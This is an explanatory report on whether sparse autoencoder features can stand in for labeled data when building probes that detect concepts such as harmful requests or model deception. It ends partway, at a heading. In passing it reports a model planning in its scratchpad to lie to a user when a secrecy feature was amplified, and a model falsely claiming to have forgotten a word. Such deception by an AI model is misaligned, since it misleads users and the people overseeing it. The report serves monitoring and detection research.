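# Can Sparse Autoencoder Features Replace Labeled Data for Training Probes?

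## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the places where labels are needed

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers normally train a probe on texts that someone has labeled as containing the concept or not. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of recurring patterns in the same activations from unlabeled text. Many of these patterns match concepts that people recognize, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or bugs in code. Since 2023 some researchers have hoped that one of these patterns could replace a trained probe, so that a new detector would need few labeled examples or none.

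Replacing labeled data with sparse autoencoder features would matter most for concepts that are hard to label. Suppose a company wants to detect when a user is seeking help with a weapon, or when the model is deceiving the user. Any reader can see that a passage is about chemistry, but the text doesn't show intent, so a nursing student and a poisoner can ask about a toxin in the same words.

Deception by a model is even harder to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A false answer alone doesn't establish that, because the model may simply be wrong. They also describe a model that researchers fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. This model is probably executing a trained response, not trying to make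 Alice believe anything. Researchers also often elicit deception by placing a model in a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a part. A prompt can even change what the model treats as true, in which case an answer that contradicts an earlier one may be honest. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to vary the prompt and watch how the behavior changes, which is a lot of work for one label. Smith and colleagues conclude that the field currently lacks the confidently labeled examples needed to evaluate a deception detector.

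Research on human liars has a similar problem. The meta-analysis *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) found that about 26% of reports had inferred who was lying from plausible or unreliable criteria. Studies with unverifiable labels also reported accuracy about 5.7 percentage points higher than studies with clear, verifiable ones. So bad labels can make a detector look better than it is. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a study of deceptive text in several languages, points to one way this can happen. The success of text classifiers seemed to depend on surface patterns that happened to match the labels.

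### How a probe works

Take one layer of a language model and one token (a word or piece of a word), and call the activation vector there $h$. It typically has a few thousand entries. A linear probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, one per entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. A high score $s$ means that the activation lies far along the direction $w$. The 2016 paper *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* introduced the linear classifier probe as a way of studying what each layer of a network contributes.

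The usual way to find $w$ and $b$ is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and then picks the weights that minimize

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right]$$

over the training examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. Here $y_i$ is the label, 1 if example $i$ contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Every term of the sum contains a label, so without labels there is nothing to minimize. A simpler relative, difference-in-means, sets $w$ to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. That needs labels too, though it can run on a handful.

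People call a probe "dense" when it uses every entry of $h$.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the same vector $h$ and does something else with it. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (Other SAEs use a different activation function at this step.) The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, and each of its entries is one feature, also called a latent. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original:

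$$\hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each feature has its own column in $W_{dec}$, which is the feature's direction, and the entry of $z$ is its level of activity on that token. Training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \,\|W_{dec,i}\|$$

averaged over a great many tokens. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to have many features active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The bet is that a model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions, and that only a few of them are in play on any given token. If so, the cheapest way to rebuild activations from few active entries should be to learn those concepts.

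This loss does not include the label $y$, so training the SAE doesn't require labeling texts as harmful or deceptive. The same dictionary is used for every concept.

The drawback is that nobody can ask for a particular concept either. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A detector built on the features can't use whatever they leave out, but a dense probe still can. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept got its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data.

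### How features get their descriptions

The features of a newly trained SAE are numbered but not labeled. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, and when there are millions of features, they usually use a language model to do it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had Claude write an explanation of a feature from examples of tokens on which it was active, then tested whether Claude could use the explanation to predict the feature's activity on new text.

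Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned this into an open-source pipeline. They recorded every feature's activity over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. To score the description, they gave it to a language model with a mixture of activating and non-activating snippets and asked which ones activated the feature. They estimated that writing the descriptions costs about 200 dollars per million features.

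The score measures how well the description fits the feature, but a detector depends on how well the feature covers the concept named in the description. According to *SAGE* (2025), which proposes an iterative alternative, descriptions written in a single pass often lack empirical validation and can fail to capture features that respond to several distinct patterns.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured part of the gap. In their motivating example, every text that activates a feature is a harmful request, but those texts can't show whether the feature activates on all harmful requests. For each feature, they had a language model write ten new texts similar to the ones that activate it, then counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Among 1,347 features that scored high on interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the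 new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations don't seem to explain this, since human annotators rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, against 83% for held-out real examples.

Only 82 of the 1,347 well-described features, about 6%, failed the test. But the test was easier than a safety team's task, because it used texts resembling what the feature already responds to. A safety team needs the feature to respond to harmful requests that look nothing like each other.

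### Scoring a detector

The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

If a detector scores three harmful requests 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in every pair except the one with scores of 0.4 and 0.5. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

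Ties count as half, which matters for SAE features because they are zero most of the time. Suppose a feature activates on one of the three harmful requests and is zero on the other two and on both harmless requests. Its AUROC is only 0.67, because it scores the harmful request higher in two of the six pairs and ties in the other four. A feature that activates only on harmful requests can therefore still be a mediocre detector if it misses many of them.

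AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold. In the first example, a threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three harmful requests with no false alarms, and a threshold of 0.3 catches all three but raises one false alarm.

### Where labels enter

"Does this method need labels?" is too coarse a question, because labels can enter a detector at four separate points:

- choosing which feature or direction to use
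- fitting weights
- setting the threshold above which the alarm goes off
- checking that the finished detector works

Five kinds of detector differ in the first two and hardly at all in the last two.

| Detector | Choosing | Fitting weights | Setting the threshold | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature chosen by its description | No labels | Nothing to fit | Safe examples, at least | Both classes |
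| Feature chosen with labels | Both classes | Nothing to fit | Safe examples, at least | Both classes |
| k-sparse SAE probe | Both classes | Both classes | Safe examples, at least | Both classes |
| Dense probe | No separate step | Both classes | Safe examples, at least | Both classes |
| One-class detector | No separate step | Safe examples only | Safe examples, at least | Both classes |

One way to choose an SAE feature is to search the feature descriptions for a word such as "deception" and use the matching feature's activity as the score. Another is to run the SAE on labeled examples and keep the feature that best separates the two classes.

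An SAE probe is a classifier trained with labels on feature activities instead of raw activations, and it is k-sparse when it uses only $k$ features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) selected the $k$ features whose average activity differed most, in absolute terms, between positive and negative training examples, with $k$ mostly 16 or 128. They then fitted a logistic regression on the activities of those features. Both steps use the labels, so a k-sparse probe is as supervised as a dense one. It may have an advantage because it has far fewer weights to fit.

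A one-class detector learns what safe examples look like and flags anything that differs from them. It needs no harmful examples for fitting, but someone still has to confirm that the safe examples are safe.

A team can set the threshold with safe examples alone if it only needs a fixed false alarm rate, such as one in a thousand. To measure how many harmful requests score below that threshold, it needs harmful examples. With a single feature, the team can instead raise the alarm whenever the feature is active at all, but then both error rates are unknown until someone measures them.

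Every detector has to be checked against labeled examples, which limits how much labeling any method can save. If a detector catches 90 of 100 labeled harmful requests, the standard error on that 90% is about 3 percentage points. With ten examples it is more than 9. A team that wants a usable estimate therefore needs roughly a hundred positive examples, even if it built the detector without any. It can also train a dense probe on most of those examples, test on the rest and rotate, so that the same labels serve for both fitting and checking. A label-free detector therefore saves only the labels that the probe would have needed beyond that hundred. Language models can write labeled examples on request (synthetic labels), which reduces the labeling work further, but such a label records what the model was told to write, not what anyone intended.

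### Three claims about features and labels

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied only a tiny one-layer model, but they already listed monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature as one use of a good dictionary. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that looked like candidates for such monitoring, including features for secrecy, influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, and developing biological weapons. Some of these features also influenced the model's behavior. When the researchers held the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activity, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

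They also argued that a dictionary can save work. It is trained once and yields millions of features, and finding the relevant one typically takes "one or a few well-chosen prompts", whereas a linear probe may need a purpose-built dataset for every concept. In a few case studies, they built difference-in-means directions from the same examples that had led them to a feature. They couldn't interpret any of those directions, and most of them failed to steer the model as intended. This is some evidence that features do better when examples are very few, but it concerns interpreting and steering a model. They didn't report hits and false alarms, and they left open whether the advantage would be compelling in practice.

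"A few well-chosen prompts" still serve as a small number of labels. Templeton and colleagues often looked for features that were active on every prompt in one set and inactive on a contrasting set, which is a way of using labeled examples to choose a feature. To find their unsafe-code feature, they went further and fitted a linear classifier to a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code.

The researchers warned against reading much into the existence of the safety-related features. Knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a model's training data includes many human stories of betrayal. For example, the texts that most strongly activated the treacherous-turn feature include a complaint about bait-and-switch tactics in corporate acquisitions. The researchers wrote that their report "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety",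 and in later tests features with deception in their descriptions often failed to activate while a model was lying. In the report's case study of an untruthful answer, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. Just before the reply, they noticed an active feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they said they might not have predicted. Someone searching the descriptions for "deception" would probably have missed it.

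Out of this work came three claims that people often run together:

- Features need no labels. Someone picks a feature by its description and it works as a detector, with labels used only to set the threshold and check the result. The fair comparison is with a dense probe that had labels to train on.
- Features need fewer labels. Kantamneni and colleagues set out to test a version of this, hypothesizing that a basis of concept-like features would help a probe when training data are scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled. Settling it means training both kinds of probe on the same small number of examples and seeing which does better.
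- Features generalize better from the same labels. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, suggested that classifiers built on features may carry over better to other languages and input formats. This is a claim about distribution shift, where the data a detector meets in use differ from the data it was trained on.

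The claim about generalization could hold even if the other two fail. An SAE probe might need just as many labels as a dense probe to do well on English requests and still lose less accuracy on Korean ones. That would save labels only for a team that would otherwise have to collect a new set in Korean.

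## Why features might need fewer labels, in theory and in simulation

SAE features may need fewer labels because picking one detector from a fixed list should take fewer examples than fitting thousands of weights. An SAE supplies such a list without labeled data. Basic statistics can estimate how many labels are needed to pick from it.

### The cost of choosing from a list

Suppose a team has one SAE feature and a fixed rule for using it, such as raising the alarm whenever the feature is active at all. The rule has some true accuracy $a$, the share of all requests that it classifies correctly. The team labels $n$ randomly drawn requests and finds that the rule gets a share $\hat a$ of them right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits how often $\hat a$ can mislead:

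$$P(|\hat a - a| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Now suppose the team has $M$ such rules, one per feature, and tests all of them on the same $n$ requests. The chance that at least one estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), which is $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n = \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

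labels. With $\delta = 0.05$, the team can be 95% confident that every one of its estimates is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The label counts come out as follows.

| Candidates | Labels for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Labels for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 185 | 738 |
| 20 features shortlisted by description | 335 | 1,337 |
| 131,072 features (a common dictionary size) | 774 | 3,095 |
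| 34 million features | 1,052 | 4,207 |

A larger dictionary requires few extra labels, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each doubling adds about 35 labels. Testing a shortlist of 20 features instead of all 131,072 takes 439 fewer labels, but this helps only if the shortlist contains a good feature.

The first row shows that even when the team finds a feature by its description, it needs up to 185 labels to estimate the feature's accuracy to within 10 percentage points.

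These are worst-case bounds, and fewer labels are often enough. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any detector, including one that is right half the time, where estimates are noisiest. For a single detector that is about 90% accurate, the usual normal approximation gives roughly 35 labels instead of 185. Searching the dictionary also takes fewer labels if it contains a perfect detector, because the team can discard every feature that makes a single mistake. A feature with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so $n = \ln(M/\delta)/\varepsilon$ labels are enough to eliminate all such features. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 148 labels for the whole dictionary.

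Some ordinary choices, however, increase the number of labels needed. The team has to fix the rules before looking at the labels. Trying 100 thresholds per feature is like having 100 times as many features, which adds about 230 labels at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Accuracy is also the wrong measure when harmful requests are rare, since a detector that flags nothing will almost always be right. The team can apply the same bound to the share of harmful requests caught, but then $n$ counts only harmful examples, which are usually scarce.

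A dense probe chooses among infinitely many directions, so it has no finite $M$. In worst-case bounds for linear classifiers, the number of weights roughly takes the place of $\ln M$. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, a dense probe has about 2,300 weights, while $\ln M$ is about 12 for a dictionary of 131,072 features. The practical gap is probably much smaller, because the usual penalty on large weights stops a probe from using most of this freedom. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect an advantage for features, but little indication of its size.

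The advantage also shrinks if one feature isn't enough. There are more than $10^{68}$ ways to choose 16 features from 131,072. Even a rule without weights, such as flagging an input when any of the 16 is active, would need about 8,100 labels under the same bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Researchers avoid this search by ranking features individually. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), for example, ranks them by the difference in average activity between the classes, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. This takes little compute, but the 16 best individual features may not form the best combination.

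Most importantly, the bound concerns only how well a team can measure its candidate features, so the argument works only if one of them is good. The feature with the highest measured accuracy will have a true accuracy at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best feature in the dictionary. If the best feature is right 60% of the time, the team can use 774 labels to estimate that accuracy but not to improve it.

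### What the encoder can add and what it loses

An SAE computes its features only from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough classifier, a team could always do at least as well on the raw activations as on the features. But an encoder can put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can store a concept as a direction that is still hard to read with a linear probe, because the directions of other concepts overlap with it. In the paper's example, a model stores a million concepts, with 100 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method can recover the active concepts from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000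 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one.

The overlap is most harmful when concepts occur in new combinations. Suppose concept 1 appears only with concept 2 in the training data. A linear probe for concept 1 can score well by partly tracking concept 2, and it will then fail on data where concept 1 appears with concept 3. A method that first identifies which concepts are active would not have this problem. This is an argument for better generalization more than for fewer labels, and it again assumes the dictionary contains the right concepts.

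Against this, an SAE's reconstruction loses part of the activation, as researchers have since measured for harmful intent. The usual score for reconstruction can hide how much. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few dimensions take unusually large values on certain tokens. In the middle layers of these models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE that rebuilds this direction well gets a high score even if it rebuilds everything else badly. If the direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

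$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the remaining variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

Their SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

The hidden error seems to matter little for detection. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations from which they had removed the dominant direction, then fitted classifiers to 20 features from each kind of SAE on four text classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics. In every model, average accuracy across the tasks differed by less than one percentage point between the two kinds of SAE. So the hidden error is a good reason to distrust a reconstruction score, but only weak evidence that detectors built on the features will perform badly.

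Another of their results is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on a particular feature. They trained several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed. Depending on the model, between about a third and just over half of the features in one SAE had no close match in another. The list of candidate features therefore depends partly on the seed, and a team that retrains its SAE may lose the feature it was using.

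### Reconstruction favors common concepts

SAE training minimizes reconstruction error, and a rare concept contributes little to that error, however much someone cares about it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined an average of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. The SAEs had room for exactly 3,200 features.

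In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, called TopK because it keeps only the $k$ largest entries on each input, recovered 43%. All four recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none, so the task was solvable, at least in that version. An SAE could therefore reconstruct the data well whether it succeeded or almost completely failed at recovering the true features.

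Many safety-relevant concepts are probably rare in ordinary text, so this pattern puts them at a disadvantage. The pattern also fits the earlier result for Claude 3 Sonnet, where a concept's frequency largely determined whether it had its own feature.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from a similar pattern. They assume that activations are sparse sums of underlying features and prove that, under some further conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, beginning with the most frequent. If so, a team that can't find a rare concept should train a larger SAE, and each doubling of the dictionary would add only 35 labels to the search. They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the feature directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in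 every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. It is unclear how well this carries over to the token-by-token activations that a monitor would normally use.

Nobody knows the true features behind real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. They fixed the feature directions or the encoder weights at random values in some versions, and let the directions move only slightly from a random start in others. On a benchmark that tests how well individual features detect known concepts, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The scores may be close because, with 73,728 candidates, researchers can use labels to find some features that separate the classes fairly well even if training has barely shaped their directions. In that case, a decent detection score is weak evidence that the SAE has found the concept.

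### Split, absorbed and mismatched features

Even a common concept may not have a single feature that covers it. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature from a smaller one. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't activate on some of its cases, because a more specific feature activates instead.

Both can follow from the pressure to keep few features active. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with "s" and another for words that begin with "st". The word "stone" should activate both features. But if the "st" feature's direction also includes some of the direction for "begins with s", that feature can represent both properties by itself. The "s" feature then stays off for "stone" but can still activate on "sand".

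In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found such a case in Gemma-2-2B. They used 168,964 tokens made up of English letters and asked which features track a token's first letter, where the labels are certain. In one SAE with about 4,000 features, the feature for "s" missed 682 of the test tokens that begin with "s". On 306 of these, a single feature for the fragment "st" carried the letter's direction instead. The "st" feature wasn't a clean subcategory of "s", since it also activated on "estanding".

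These errors are systematic, which makes them worse for a monitor than random misses. For example, a general feature for harmful requests could stay inactive on most requests about explosives because the dictionary has a separate feature for explosives. If such requests were rare in the team's test set, the measured catch rate would hardly drop.

Zhang and colleagues also show that allowing more features to be active at once reduces absorption but makes features too broad. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features, absorption affected 22% to 32% of the tokens they checked when 20 to 40 features were active at once, and at most 2.4% when 160 or more were active. But with 640 active, the main feature for a letter was active on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters.

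When a concept's feature splits, a probe needs more features to represent the concept. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens covered by a letter's feature in a small SAE and looked for features active mostly on those tokens in a larger SAE with the same sparsity. They typically found 579, which together covered only 75% of the tokens. A probe restricted to 16 such features would miss many of the tokens.

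Some feature splitting may be avoidable. Peng and colleagues found that as they enlarged the dictionary, a single feature detected words beginning with "a" less well at first, then better again at the largest sizes. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too tight a limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting.

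A more basic problem is that the model may not group things as people do. For each letter in each of 36 SAEs, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific feature that activated on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. In only 5% of the 936 cases, at least 70% of the tokens that activated the feature started with the letter. Most of the other features were too broad. The typical one tracked something like "this letter near the start", so the feature for "b" also activated on "getBean" and "listBox". The activations did contain information about the first letter, since a linear probe trained on labels predicted it with an accuracy of 0.958.

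Harmful intent may well have a cleaner feature than first letters, which are an odd concept for a language model. But the same mismatch could occur if the feature agreed with human judgments of harm on nearly all ordinary requests and differed on unusual ones. It would then lose its advantage under distribution shift, because it would generalize according to the model's concept of harm rather than the one the team cares about.

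### Features against probes when the truth is known

Artificial data make it possible to compare features and probes without any doubt about the labels. The standard score in these comparisons is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

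A detector with perfect precision that catches half of the cases gets 0.67.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations with 768 dimensions from 16,384 true features, about 34 of them active at a time. The data included hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if its general parent is, as well as correlations between features. They then trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million of these activations. For each SAE feature, they found the true feature with the closest direction and measured how well the SAE feature's activity predicted the true feature's. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes for the 4,096 most frequent true features averaged 0.974.

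This test favored the SAEs in two ways. The true features were straight directions by construction, which is the situation SAEs are designed for, and a true feature that no SAE feature resembled didn't lower the score. But the SAEs were also at a disadvantage, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate threshold for every probe while counting an SAE feature as positive whenever its activation was above zero.

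The larger difference is in the labels. The probes used 1.6 million labeled examples, including those for tuning the thresholds, whereas the SAE features used none because they were matched to the true features using the known directions. So the comparison shows that the SAE features are imperfect copies of the true ones, but it doesn't test what happens when labels are scarce. A probe trained on 20 examples might fall well below 0.88, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't vary the number of labels to find where the two methods would perform equally well.

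The benchmark gives more evidence that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to detection. The SAEs with the best F1 scores reconstructed the activations relatively badly. The type that picks its active features one after another reconstructed them best but was poor at detection.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a simulation that makes a more even comparison. They trained the same kind of classifier on raw activations, on SAE features and on codes from slower methods that solve an optimization problem for each activation. They then tested the classifiers on combinations of concepts held out of training. With the true dictionary, the slower approach reached an accuracy of about 0.97 at every scale they tried, from 50 to 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the dictionary, it still beat the linear probe with up to 500 concepts, with an accuracy of 0.92 to the probe's 0.83, but it fell behind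 at larger scales.

SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any scale. More training examples didn't help the SAEs catch up with the linear probe. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the slow method while keeping its dictionary didn't help much either, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. This supports the condition in the counting argument. Good features would be useful, but SAE training didn't find them in these simulations.

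Results on real activations show the same pattern, with smaller differences. On eight text classification datasets, again with Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 94.6% for SAE features, 95.6% for raw activations and 95.8% for the slow method with a learned dictionary. None of these datasets tests new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts the largest benefit.

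Zhang and colleagues report a wider gap for images, but from a less controlled comparison. They used ten classes of photographs, represented as vectors by the image model DINOv3. A linear classifier trained on labels had an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for TopK SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs. However, the linear classifier was scored on the same images used to fit it, which favors the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also note that the methods did not receive equal supervision. They used labels to choose the SAE features, but their detector then required all the chosen features to be active, with no weights to adjust.

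Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more encouraging for concepts that are missing from an SAE's training data. When the data included photographs of tench, a kind of fish, a single TopK feature detected them with an F1 of 0.98. The researchers then removed all the tench photographs and trained new SAEs. The best combination of the remaining features, again chosen with labels, still reached 0.80. With ReLU SAEs, the best combination had an F1 of 0.74. It was right about 94% of the photographs it flagged as tench but missed 39% of the tench photographs. Tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate with a linear classifier, so a subtler concept would probably do worse.

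## Features chosen by their descriptions, with no labels

In every comparison so far, the researchers had labels or the true answer to help them choose a feature. A team that uses features in place of labels has to choose one by its description alone.

The most direct test of this method uses ordinary concepts, whose presence in a text is fairly easy to establish. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of building a detector when the starting point is a one-line description of the concept. (Their benchmark also covers steering, where SAE features did badly too.)

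### The AxBench test

The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with model-written descriptions. A typical description is "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts".

Wu and colleagues tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family. For each layer they sampled 500 descriptions, then collected three kinds of text for each one:

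- Positive examples are responses to ordinary instructions in which gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, deliberately included the concept.
- Negative examples are Gemma's own responses to other instructions, with nothing in the prompt about the concept.
- Hard negatives appear only in the test set. In these, gpt-4o-mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, this could be a text about a bank that lends money.

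Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. The results below are averages over all concepts and all four layers.

| Detector | What it had for each concept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 144 labeled examples | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 144 labeled examples | 0.940 |
| Prompted language model | The description | 0.929 |
| One SAE feature, chosen with labels | 144 labeled examples | 0.917 |
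| Bag of words | 144 labeled examples | 0.914 |
| One SAE feature, chosen by description | The description | 0.695 |
| PCA | The positive examples | 0.652 |

The prompted language model is gpt-4o-mini, which read each text and rated how strongly the concept was present. The bag of words is a logistic regression on word counts and doesn't use activations. PCA (principal component analysis) uses only the positive examples and takes the direction along which their activations vary most.

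The feature whose description matched the concept therefore ranked a text with the concept above one without it only about 70% of the time. That is close to PCA and far below everything else in the table.

To choose a feature with labels, Wu and colleagues scored every feature in the same SAE on the 144 training examples and kept the one with the highest AUROC. They fitted no weights, so the labels affected only which feature was chosen. This change alone closed 90% of the gap between the described feature and difference-in-means. The SAE therefore usually contained a feature that performed well, but choosing by description didn't find it. The 144 labels were also far fewer than the 774 in the worst-case bound for a dictionary of 131,072 features.

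A feature can separate the examples without representing the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues used labels to find the single feature that best distinguished categories of news. It had an AUROC of 0.99, but its description was about mathematical and programming notation. They concluded that the feature was responding to the length of the texts.

Labels can also be used to find good detectors without an SAE. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used 600 labeled texts to choose one SAE feature per class, then used the same method to choose one coordinate of the data from before sparse training. The plain coordinate beat the average SAE feature in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18 AUROC. The 0.917 in AxBench may therefore come partly from the labels and the large number of candidates rather than from the SAE.

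### When the concept is rare

About half of the AxBench test texts contain the concept, which is unrealistic for most monitoring. Wu and colleagues also measured F1 after adding 3,600 negative examples per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive.

The described features scored an F1 of 0.24 to 0.32, depending on the layer, while difference-in-means scored 0.71 to 0.79. When half of the texts were positive, the described features had scored 0.70 to 0.78, but a detector that flags every text would get 0.67 there. Wu and colleagues left the feature chosen with labels out of this comparison, so it's unclear how well it would have done.

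The two scores together imply that the described features activated on many texts without the concept, as well as missing some texts with it. A feature that never activated on texts without the concept would have to activate on 39% of the texts with it to reach an AUROC of 0.695, since ties count as half. Its F1 would then be 0.56, however rare the concept was, but the measured F1 was about half that.

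Even these F1 scores are optimistic for a team without labels. Wu and colleagues used labels to find the thresholds that maximized F1, so any others would have scored the same or lower on those texts.

### Does AxBench exaggerate the gap?

The benchmark makes the task easier for SAEs by taking every concept from the SAE's own list, so a matching description always exists. A safety team may not find a description for the concept it needs, partly because companies can edit the lists. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an SAE from the company Goodfire with 65,536 features, but found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features.

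In other ways the benchmark puts features chosen by description at a disadvantage. The bag of words scored 0.914, so the positive and negative texts must have differed a lot in vocabulary. Some of that difference comes from the concept itself, since texts about JSON contain the word "JSON". But gpt-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote most of the negative ones, so a trained detector could also score well by learning which model wrote a text. A feature chosen by its description can't learn this. Vocabulary doesn't explain all of the results, though, because with 1% positives the bag of words fell to an F1 of 0.52 to 0.56, well below difference-in-means.

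Hard negatives are a better check, since gpt-4o-mini wrote those too. Each concept has only a handful of them, so they barely affect the main scores. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) reported results on them separately for ten AxBench concepts, using one layer of Gemma-2-9B. They compared the described feature with a difference-in-means direction built from 25 sentences a language model had written in closely matched pairs. The feature scored 0.704 and the direction 0.892 against all negatives, compared with 0.693 and 0.856 against hard negatives alone. The gap shrank only from 0.19 to 0.16, so most of it seems real, although ten concepts is a small sample.

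The way the benchmark turns token scores into a score for the whole text may also be a problem. Wu and colleagues describe taking the maximum over tokens in one part of the paper and the mean in another. The mean would penalize a feature that activates strongly on one or two words of a long response. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) detected concepts with directions trained on labels, and using only the most strongly activated tokens raised F1 by 13 to 18 points over the mean on three text datasets. But Balasubramanian and Feizi took the maximum for the described feature, and it still scored only 0.704, compared with 0.659 at the same layer for Wu and colleagues' 500 concepts. Averaging might explain a few points of the gap, but probably not much more.

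### When the description is wrong

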